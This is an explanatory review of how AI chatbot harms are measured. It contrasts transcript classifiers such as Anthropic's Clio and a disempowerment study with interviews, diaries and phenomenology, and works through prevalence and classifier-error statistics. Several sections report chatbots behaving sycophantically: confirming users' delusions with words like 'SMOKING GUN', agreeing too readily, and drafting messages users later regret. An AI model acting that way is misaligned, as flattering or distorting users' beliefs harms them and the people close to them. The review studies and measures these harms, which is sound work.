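# What interviews, diaries and phenomenological research reveal about AI harms that transcript metrics miss

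## What kinds of evidence show how AI affects people?

People use AI chatbots for work, advice, company and help with personal decisions, and some of them come to harm. Researchers study this harm using two main kinds of evidence. The first is transcripts, the stored text of conversations between users and chatbots. AI companies hold these and sort them in bulk using language models, the kind of program that also writes the chatbot's replies. The second comes from asking people directly, through interviews, diaries and close study of how an experience felt to the person who had it. Some of the researchers who do this work at the same companies. The two approaches can give very different pictures of the same events, as an invented case illustrates.

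A woman has fallen out with her sister over a cancelled visit. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks for a message that is firm but not unkind. The chatbot writes four sentences about boundaries and needing some space. She types "perfect, thanks" and closes the window, so the transcript ends with a user who appears satisfied.

She sends the message unchanged. Her sister answers with one line and stops calling on Sundays. Each waits for the other to call, and after some months they have lost touch. None of this passes through the chatbot, so the company that runs it has no record of the estrangement.

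The woman agreed with every sentence of the message at the time, but when she rereads it later, she does not recognise herself in it. She would never have said "boundaries" to her sister, for example.

### Four ways to study such a case

A transcript metric is a number that researchers get by sorting transcripts automatically, such as the share of chats that show signs of dependence. A classifier, now usually a language model with written instructions, assigns each conversation to a category. An analyst using this method can cover millions of conversations and has every word that the woman and the chatbot typed. But the analyst has to infer whether she sent the message, whether she changed it first and what happened as a result. People inside the companies acknowledge this limit. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote that its transcript tool covered only what happened within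 conversations and that users might adapt a chatbot's output after the chat ends. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations, ends with a call for user interviews.

An interview is a conversation that a researcher steers for a purpose. *Interviews in the social sciences* (Knott, Summers and colleagues, 2022) describes the semi-structured kind, in which the interviewer brings a list of topics and follows up freely, so people can explain in their own words how they understand their world. The interviewer hears the woman's account directly, but must infer what she did that evening and what her sister thought of it from a memory that is several months old.

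In a diary study, people repeatedly record events and feelings close to when they occur. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022) write in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a review of methods that prompt people for reports during daily life, that the short gap leaves less room for memory errors. A researcher could read what the woman wrote on the night of the message and on the Sundays when the phone did not ring, but would have to infer that she was describing that day and not how she usually feels. Stone and colleagues also point out that an occasional argument with a spouse is unlikely to coincide with a handful of prompts a day over one week. A single message to a sister would be just as easy to miss.

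Phenomenological research usually starts from long interviews or written accounts. *How phenomenology can help us learn from the experiences of others* (Neubauer, Witkop and Varpio, 2019) defines it as the study of what a person experienced and how they experienced it. A phenomenologist would focus on the woman's remark that the words did not feel like hers and try to describe that strangeness closely. From her description, the researcher must infer which parts belong to the experience in general and which only to her.

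### Harm, and what it takes to measure it

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the intergovernmental body OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly do so. It counts psychological harm as harm to health. Under these definitions, the woman's case was at most a hazard on the evening of the message, and it became an incident if the estrangement later damaged her mental health. If she is only sad and estranged from her sister, the case fits awkwardly, because the definition of harm covers health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment but has no separate category for relationships.

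A wider definition of harm is more useful for chatbots. Harm is an actual change for the worse in someone's life, whether in their health, relationships, finances or ability to judge and act for themselves. It can fall on people who never opened the chatbot, such as the sister. An estrangement is not always harmful, because some people are better off without a particular relative, and nobody could tell from the transcript whether this one was.

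Harm in this sense is a construct, something researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from income, wealth, education and occupation. Dependence on a chatbot and the loss of one's own voice in a message to a relative are also constructs.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a process from political science for turning a construct into a number. Researchers begin with a broad idea, here perhaps "leaning too heavily on AI in personal matters". They narrow it to an explicit definition, say "letting a chatbot decide what to tell someone close, without working out one's own view". They choose observable signs, such as a request for a complete message and acceptance of the draft without changes. Then they build an instrument, for instance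 written instructions for a classifier, and apply it to a set of conversations to get the measurements.

The woman's chat has both signs, so this instrument would flag it. It would also flag a woman who knew what she wanted to say, was tired, and was glad to see it well put. The mistake comes from the choice of signs, so a more careful classifier would repeat it. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad idea to an instrument, which hides such choices from anyone who doesn't understand how the instrument works. They want researchers to keep the definition and its signs separate from the technical work, partly so that users and other affected people can argue about them. The woman has something to contribute to that discussion, and she doesn't need technical knowledge to take part.

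Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. Suppose a different classifier, built to find chats that end badly for the user, is run on the sister transcript ten times and returns "no concern" each time. Its output is perfectly reliable on this transcript but wrong. Now suppose an interviewer talks to the woman in March and again in September, and she blames the chatbot the first time and herself the second. That looks unreliable, but she may have changed her mind. Similarly, Jacobs and Wallach note that height readings that differ over the decades don't necessarily mean the ruler is bad, because most adults shrink as they age.

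When someone measures a height with a ruler, a slip of the hand or a tilt of the ruler adds a random error to each reading. If these errors centre on zero, the average of many readings settles on the true height. But if two centimetres have been sawn off the bottom of the ruler without changing the numbers, the average settles two centimetres too high, however many readings anyone takes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, connects random error with reliability and systematic error, such as the extra two centimetres, with validity. A company with a million transcripts can make its random error very small. But if people seldom go back to a chatbot to report an estrangement, the company will count too few estrangements, and another million transcripts will not correct the undercount.

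Researchers cannot check a measurement against a construct's true value, so they judge validity by degree, using several kinds of evidence. One is whether the measurement agrees with others of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement can mislead when the measurements share a flaw. For example, two scores for the risk of reoffending may agree closely because both treat arrests as if they were crimes. Two classifiers may similarly agree because both take "perfect, thanks" at face value. An interview is a better check on a classifier than a second classifier is, because interview errors have different sources, such as faulty memory or a wish to look good.

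Prevalence can mean the share of conversations in which something occurs or the share of people it happens to. Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 chats in a year, and 20 of them each have one chat like the woman's. That is 20 chats in 100,000, or 0.02 per cent, but 20 people in 1,000, or 2 per cent. A reader who mistakes the share of chats for the share of people will think the problem affects a hundredth as many people as it does.

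### Four questions to ask of the evidence

Studies of AI harm often appear to disagree when they are answering different questions: whether a harm exists, what it consists of, how common it is, or whether AI caused it. No single method can answer all four. Petticrew and Roberts (2003) made the general argument for public health in *Evidence, hierarchies, and typologies*, where they preferred matching types of research to types of question over putting all research in a single ranking.

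One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm exists. If the woman's account is accurate, she lost touch with her sister after sending a message that a chatbot wrote, and statistics about other users don't change that. Researchers can find such a case through an interview and check part of it against the transcript. A search of transcripts that finds no estrangements is much weaker evidence that there are none, because so little of an estrangement appears in the chat.

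Interviews and phenomenological research help with the difficult question of what a harm consists of, because the people affected can name features that the researcher had not thought to look for. An analyst checking the sister transcript for false information or bad advice would find neither, since the draft was polite and the advice arguably sensible. By the woman's account, the trouble was that she sent her sister something she would not have said. A diary adds the order of events, such as whether the unease came before the silence or only after it.

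Estimating how common a harm is requires numbers and, more importantly, a fair sample. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011), a guide for doctors, ranks current local surveys of random samples highest for the question of how common a problem is, and collections of individual cases near the bottom. Thirty interviews with people who answered an advertisement about chatbots and family quarrels would be almost useless for estimating frequency, however good the interviews were. Transcripts are far better for estimating how common a kind of conversation is. A company could use them to estimate how often its users ask for messages to relatives and accept the first draft. Estimating how often a lost relationship follows would require a survey, or follow-up with a random sample of those users.

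Cause is the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. The sisters were already quarrelling, and might have lost touch even if the woman had written the message herself or sent nothing. People whose relationships are failing may be especially likely to ask a chatbot for help with a difficult message, in which case estrangement and chatbot use would go together even if the chatbot made no difference. The woman may be sure that the message ended the relationship, but she can't compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. An interviewer can still learn something about cause by asking her what happened step by step. The wording is a more likely cause if the sister replied "this doesn't sound like you", and a less likely one if the sister had already decided to break off contact.

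Howick and colleagues rank randomised trials, and systematic reviews of them, highest as evidence on the harms of medical treatments. In a trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. A researcher could randomly assign volunteers to write difficult messages either with a chatbot or alone, then compare how their relationships fared. The result would be an average over the volunteers and would not settle what happened between these two sisters. A trial could also miss rare harms. If chatbot drafts ended a close relationship for one user in 5,000 within a year, a year-long trial with 1,000 people in the chatbot group would have about a four in five chance of seeing no such cases. The trial would also have to run long enough for the harm to appear. The sisters took months to lose touch, and a researcher who checked after a week would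 have found only a one-line reply and perhaps one missed Sunday call.

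## How do AI companies measure harm from transcripts, and what have they found?

A trial that follows people for a year is slow and expensive, whereas an AI company already has its users' chats, though reading them is hard. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that users send millions of messages a day, many are private, and some would distress the staff who had to read them. Anthropic therefore built Clio, a tool in which language models read the chats and staff normally see only summaries of large groups of them. The company's later studies of harm build on Clio.

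### How Clio works

Clio first extracts attributes of each chat, called "facets", such as its length, language or topic. Ordinary code can measure length by counting the messages. A language model writes a short description of the topic, with instructions to leave out anything private.

Clio then groups similar chats. It converts each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means places a set number of centre points among the embeddings, assigns each chat to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Two requests for help with a family quarrel can end up in the same group even if they share hardly any words.

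A language model then reads a sample of chats from each group and writes a title and a summary, again leaving out private details. A large run produces thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy from broad headings, such as writing assistance, to narrow ones, such as help with a dark comedy. Analysts browse the result as a tree or a map, and can colour the map by another facet to see, for instance, where the chatbot most often refused a request.

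Clio has two further privacy protections. It discards groups with too few chats or accounts, and a language model checks the finished summaries and removes any that still reveal private information. In Anthropic's own test on 5,000 chats, no private information remained in the final output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, studies attacks meant to extract private information from this kind of output. Because Clio discards small groups, analysts studying harm never see patterns that affect only a handful of users.

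Anthropic relaxes these rules when it looks for abuse. It runs Clio without the minimum group size or the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No chat broke the company's rules on its own, and the coordination was visible only when Clio grouped the chats together.

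To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can identify a chat's topic, at least when the topic is clear, but it is little evidence of whether a language model can recognise harm. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and recommend using it alongside surveys, qualitative studies and assessments of real-world impact.

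### Counting emotional conversations

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) was an early use of Clio on a question close to harm. The researchers started with about 4.5 million chats and removed those in which people were producing content such as stories or blog posts. They then looked for "affective" conversations, in which someone talks to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need, such as for relationship advice, counselling or company. They found 131,484, or 2.9 per cent of the total. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all chats. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had found similarly low rates of emotional use on ChatGPT.

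The researchers also had a model rate the user's mood from −1 to +1, and compared the first three messages with the last three. People typically sounded slightly more positive at the end. Anthropic found this reassuring, but cautioned that it had measured people's language, not their feelings. In addition, a user who opens by describing a problem will sound gloomy at the start whatever happens afterwards.

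None of these numbers measures how often people were harmed. The 2.9 per cent figure measures how common one type of use is, and the same use might help one person and hurt another. Anthropic left delusions out of the study. It also did not follow individual users over time, so it could not tell whether any were becoming dependent.

### Defining disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring harm itself. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might instead pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest, against her own values.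 Or she might know what she thinks but, short of time, submit a comment the chatbot wrote that does not express her view. This last case is much like that of the woman who sent her sister a message that did not sound like her.

Under this definition, relying on a chatbot is not disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use GPS has lost a skill, but they can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

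The definition of disempowerment depends on what a person truly values, which a transcript rarely shows. Privacy restrictions also limited Sharma and colleagues to single chats, so they could not check whether a user came back a week later with second thoughts. They therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a chat that could lead to disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes what the patient understands about an illness, and so could disempower the patient. Whether this happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interests.

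The researchers wrote instructions for rating three kinds of disempowerment potential. They added four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowering in themselves but were expected to make disempowerment more likely. Each has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe.

| What the classifier rates | Meaning | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The chat could give the user false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot |
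| Value judgment distortion potential | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | "I only trust your ethical guidance" |
| Action distortion potential | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the chatbot | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |
| Authority projection (amplifying factor) | The user treats the chatbot as a superior authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |
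| Attachment (amplifying factor) | The user forms a strong emotional bond with the chatbot | "I don't know who I am without you" |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying factor) | The user needs the chatbot to cope with daily life | "I can't get through my day without you" |
| Vulnerability (amplifying factor) | The user is in distressing circumstances | The user is in an acute crisis or imminent danger |

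The full instructions are much longer than these summaries, and some of the choices in them affect what the numbers mean. For example, a chatbot's confident claim about another person's feelings counts towards reality distortion potential, because neither the chatbot nor the user can know what that person feels. In one example of a severe case, a user believes that her husband is a narcissist who is poisoning her, and the chatbot supports this over more than 40 messages and urges her to leave. The classifier cannot tell whether the husband is poisoning her. It can judge only whether the chatbot sounded more certain than the evidence in the chat allowed, so a chat can score as severe even if the user's belief is true.

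The levels also reflect a researcher's judgment of when a chat becomes worrying, and users might disagree. The researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to invent borderline examples and ask a researcher how to rate each one, until the boundaries between levels seemed clear.

### Four stages, from 1.5 million chats to a set of summaries

Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer chats from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 62 per cent of the chats in that period used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The analysis had four stages:

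1. Screening. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed chats with no real bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical work. It also removed chats in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers did not think a chatbot should empower those. This left 110,233 chats, or 7.35 per cent.
2. Severity rating. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining chats for each kind of disempowerment potential and each amplifying factor. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs of actualised disempowerment, meaning evidence in the chat that the user had in fact adopted a false belief or acted against their values.
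3. Summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote structured descriptions of the relevant behaviour in the chats.
4. Clustering. As in Clio, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The summaries contain illustrative phrases but not users' exact words.

### What the chats contained

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of chats, or about one in 1,300, making it the most common of the three kinds at the severe level. The other two each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 chats. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one chat in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The study does not estimate how many people were involved.

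Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of chats on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with around 5 per cent for both society and culture and health and wellness. Software development made up roughly 40 per cent of all chats but had a rate below 1 per cent, which pulls the overall average down. A company that looked only at the average could miss a problem concentrated among people who ask about their partners and families.

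In the chats with reality distortion potential, the chatbot rarely invented things outright. Most often it agreed too readily with something the user already believed, and the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. In one group of severe cases, users described being watched or followed, and the chatbot treated ordinary events as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The beliefs tended to grow more elaborate as the chats went on.

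Users who left moral judgments to the chatbot typically asked whether they or someone close to them was in the wrong, and the chatbot gave a verdict on the person's character. These chats mostly stayed at the same level instead of escalating. Complete scripts were the most common form of action distortion potential, especially for messages in personal relationships. Users often accepted them with a word like "perfect", as the woman did with the message to her sister.

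Those descriptions deserve less confidence than the headline rates. Sharma and colleagues had a model describe the chats and a model write group summaries from those descriptions. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 categorise the summaries to estimate how common each pattern was. During development, they noticed that the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

The amplifying factors behaved largely as the researchers expected. Disempowerment potential and signs of actual disempowerment were both more common in chats with higher levels of vulnerability, attachment, dependency or authority projection. This supports using the factors as warning signs. However, the same model rated the factors and the outcomes from the same text, so a dramatic chat could score highly on both just because of its tone.

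### Why users' approval is a poor guide

Sharma and colleagues separately analyzed more than 500,000 chats that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Chats with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users who had apparently come to believe something false also gave above-average ratings. But users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave ratings well below average, which fits the regret many of them expressed.

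Users who press these buttons are not a random sample, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence of safety, because a person who has just adopted a false belief has no reason to complain about it.

Companies also use preferences in training, so the researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies the model scored highest did not raise or lower the share of disempowering ones by much.

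Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated chats over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

### Signs of harm that had already happened

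The classifier found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of chats (about 720) and of actualised action distortion in 0.018 per cent (about 270). Some users had ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs the chatbot had supported, and most of them still held those beliefs. Others had sent a message drafted by the chatbot and came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

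Sharma and colleagues say that these rates are probably a lower bound. Users who regret a message may never tell the chatbot, or may do so in a new chat that the researchers could not connect to the old one. Users who don't know they were misled will not report it. The screening stage also removes some relevant chats before they reach the main classifier. These errors make the rates too low, but false alarms would make them too high, and because the events are so rare, even a few false alarms in every 10,000 chats would matter.

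Sharma and colleagues found no actualised distortion of value judgments in their main sample, but they do not treat this as evidence that there were no cases. A false belief can become visible when someone acts on it, and a message that felt wrong can lead to an apology or an argument, but when a person's sense of right and wrong has shifted, the new judgment may simply feel like their own. The method could detect the change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same chat. The researchers compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. However, they report an approval rate for this category in the rated chats, so the classifier seems to have flagged some cases there.

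They thought interviews could help here by showing how users themselves experience empowerment and disempowerment. This matters because a definition built on a person's own values needs that person's account of those values. They also proposed analysing several chats from the same user to see how small effects add up over time.

### How the researchers checked the ratings

To test the severity ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language chats on all seven scales, which made 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same level in 74.29 per cent of cases and came within one level in 96.29 per cent. Coming within one level is a lenient test because there are only four levels. A rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every chat except the severe ones. Because only one person labelled the chats, the test does not show how closely a second person would have agreed.

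The 50 chats came from users who had left feedback. The researchers included extra chats that an earlier classifier had rated as severe, because a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none with severe reality distortion potential. The test therefore measures agreement on an unusual set of chats rather than on ordinary traffic.

The researchers tested the screening model on 5,000 chats with user feedback. It wrongly removed 12.07 per cent of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on any scale. If its error rate was the same in the main sample, about one relevant chat in eight never reached the second stage.

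The classifiers for actualised disempowerment were the least rigorously tested. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the output matched their own judgment on a handful of real examples, and they had no examples for value judgments. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious cases when they searched the larger dataset. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish an error rate. They also say that their results offer a broad picture and should not be read as precise estimates.

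### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year, gives these figures:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
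| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. On that basis, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

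OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods develop. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused a user's crisis, because someone already in crisis may have turned to it for help.

The same publication reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in difficult conversations. They judged 39 to 52 per cent fewer replies undesirable from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This is moderate agreement, since two people answering a yes-or-no question at random would agree about half the time. It suggests that even experts often differ about what a chatbot should say to someone in distress. The agreement rate does not measure how accurately OpenAI identifies such users, and OpenAI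 gives no comparable figure for whether clinicians would agree that the flagged users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional reliance.

OpenAI's figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because OpenAI counts weekly users and messages, Anthropic counts conversations, and the two companies use different definitions.

### Newer figures from 2026

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled 1 million chats from March and April of that year and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6 per cent of these were requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The filtering keeps heavy users from dominating the result, so the figure is closer to a share of people than Anthropic's earlier figures are.

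The study then measured sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. The classifier found it in 9 per cent of guidance chats overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users challenged Claude's answer and 9 per cent when they did not. Users challenged Claude most in relationship chats.

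Anthropic used these patterns to create artificial conversations for training its next models. Researchers tested these models by having them continue real chats in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had also changed between the models, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training data. The researchers also could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or what people did next, so they proposed follow-up interviews.

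OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. That figure describes use, and a teenager who does homework with ChatGPT may also confide in it. Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI's first full report on teenage use followed in the autumn.

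### What transcripts do well

The most obvious advantage of transcripts is scale. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a researcher who read 1,000 random chats would have about a five in six chance of seeing no actualised action distortion. With 1.5 million chats, Sharma and colleagues found enough cases to group and describe. They could also compare topics, and found that the rate was low overall but much higher in chats about relationships.

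Transcript studies can also be quick and cheap. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published a study of chats from mid-December 2025, and Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 chats at $48.81. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and its staff used Clio soon after the launch to look for unexpected problems. A company probably couldn't recruit and interview enough users that quickly.

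Transcripts preserve exact wording that can be lost when a user describes the chat later. A user might report both "he may be interested in you" and "he definitely loves you" as "it said he liked me", but only the second is the kind of overconfident claim that Sharma and colleagues were looking for. A classifier can process the original sentence even when privacy rules keep the analyst from seeing it.

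Transcripts are also the best evidence of what the chatbot did. A user may not notice that it dropped a sensible objection after she complained twice, and she can't know whether it does the same with other people. Researchers can count how often this happens and give a new model the same conversation to see whether it does better. That makes transcripts especially useful to engineers, because the chatbot's behavior is the part of the situation they can change.

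Finally, a transcript does not fade or change in light of later events, as memory can. After an estrangement, a woman may sincerely remember that the chatbot told her to cut off contact, when she raised the idea herself and the chatbot agreed. Few people could reliably say who suggested what first in a conversation of 100 messages, but the transcript has every message in order.

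## How accurate are the counts that transcript classifiers produce?

Published rates of harm come from counting the labels given to transcripts, and a transcript's label depends on who reads it. Two people can read the same 100 messages and disagree about whether the user has come to depend on the chatbot, and a classifier's label can differ from both of theirs. When a harm is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the count. The count can also be misleading when every label is correct.

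### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually test a classifier by asking people to label some of the same chats and working out how often the labels match. The percentage can look excellent when harm is rare, because two raters who both find almost nothing will almost always agree. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

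A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters check 100 chats for signs of dependence. Both flag the same 2 chats, both pass the same 92, and each flags 3 that the other passes, so they agree on 94 per cent. If each had flagged 5 per cent of chats at random, both would have flagged the same chat 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would have passed it 90.25 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5 per cent, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A third rater who marked every chat harmless would agree with either of them on 95 chats, one more than they agreed on with each other, but would have a kappa of zero.

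Kappa is unstable when events are rare, because it depends on a handful of positive cases. If one rater changed her mind and also flagged a single disputed chat, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.52. A more stable figure needs more positive cases than a random sample of ordinary chats is likely to contain.

Raw agreement with human labels can make a classifier look more accurate than it is when most replies get the same label. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used a language model to play users with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder in conversations with the app Replika. A second model labelled Replika's replies, and its judgments of harm matched human ones in 86.8 per cent of 250 exchanges. But it marked only 15.2 per cent of all replies as harmful, so a program that always answered "not harmful"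 would have scored about 85 per cent on a sample with the same mix. The model's labels for the style of reply matched human ones in 84 per cent of 100 exchanges. About 91 per cent of all replies were labelled supportive or mirroring, so a program that gave every reply that label might have beaten the classifier.

### Near misses on a severity scale

Some tests of classifiers count a rating as correct if it falls within one level of the human's. Suppose a scale has four levels, with "mild" second and "severe" highest. If 10 of 100 test chats are severe, a classifier that always answers "mild" scores 90 per cent. Random guessing scores 62.5 per cent when the chats are spread evenly over the four levels. Sharma and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it scored higher on this kind of test, although Sonnet matched the human's exact level slightly more often.

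The test also doesn't account for the boundaries that determine which chats are included in a published count. A classifier that rated every moderate chat as severe would always be within one level, yet it could multiply the number of severe chats several times. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and still corrects for chance agreement, would be more informative. So would a separate kappa for each boundary used in the headline figures.

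### Rare harms and false alarms

A classifier can miss harmful chats or flag harmless ones, so measuring its accuracy takes two rates. Sensitivity is the share of harmful chats it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless chats it flags.

In a hypothetical set of 1.5 million chats, 0.076 per cent are truly harmful, matching the rate that Sharma and colleagues reported for severe reality distortion potential. The classifier detects 90 per cent of the harmful chats and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones.

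| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chats | 1,026 | 114 | 1,140 |
| Harmless chats | 1,499 | 1,497,361 | 1,498,860 |
| All chats | 2,525 | 1,497,475 | 1,500,000 |

This classifier labels 99.9 per cent of chats correctly, but only 41 per cent of the chats it flags involve harm. It flags 0.168 per cent of all chats, more than twice the true rate of harm.

Pinterest faces almost the same problem when it estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1 per cent, about half of all flags are wrong. They worry more about false alarms than missed cases, because missing a tenth of the cases lowers the count by a tenth, whereas false alarms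 can double or triple it. They add that the content their system wrongly flags is rarely innocent and usually comes close to breaking the rules. The same may be true of chats. If so, an inflated count would still point to a real problem but exaggerate its size.

Whether a raw count is too high or too low depends on how common the harm is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the true rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel out. With the error rates assumed above, that rate is about 1 per cent. The classifier would overcount rarer harms and undercount more common ones.

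A mediocre classifier can give a good total when its false alarms and missed cases roughly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, reports that a classifier flagged 26.1 per cent of the add-ons. Correcting for its errors raised the estimate only to 26.5 per cent. The same classifier wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of harmless add-ons, a rate that would produce about 87,000 false alarms in 1.5 million harmless chats.

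Sharma and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.076 per cent of all chats, so false alarms cannot have exceeded that share. But they sent only 110,233 chats to the main classifier, which flagged about 1,140, or roughly 1 per cent. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent at that stage would be enough to produce every flag, and their test on 50 chats could not distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from zero. The worked example therefore does not show that the published figure is double the true one, which could be well below the published figure, or above it if the classifier missed many cases.

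### Correcting the count

If researchers know both error rates, they can work backwards from the apparent rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for disease screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same derivation for language models. The apparent rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

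Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.001683 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.076 per cent, which is the true rate. The correction fixes the total but does not identify which flags are wrong, so if researchers then summarise the flagged chats, 59 per cent of their material will still be false alarms.

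The result also depends heavily on the false-positive rate used in the formula. The next table keeps the same classifier, whose actual false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, and varies only the rate the researchers believe it has.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.13% |
| 0.10% (correct) | 0.076% |
| 0.15% | 0.020% |
| 0.17% | below zero, which is impossible |

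Mistakes about sensitivity do much less damage. If the researchers assumed 80 per cent instead of 90, they would get 0.086 per cent.

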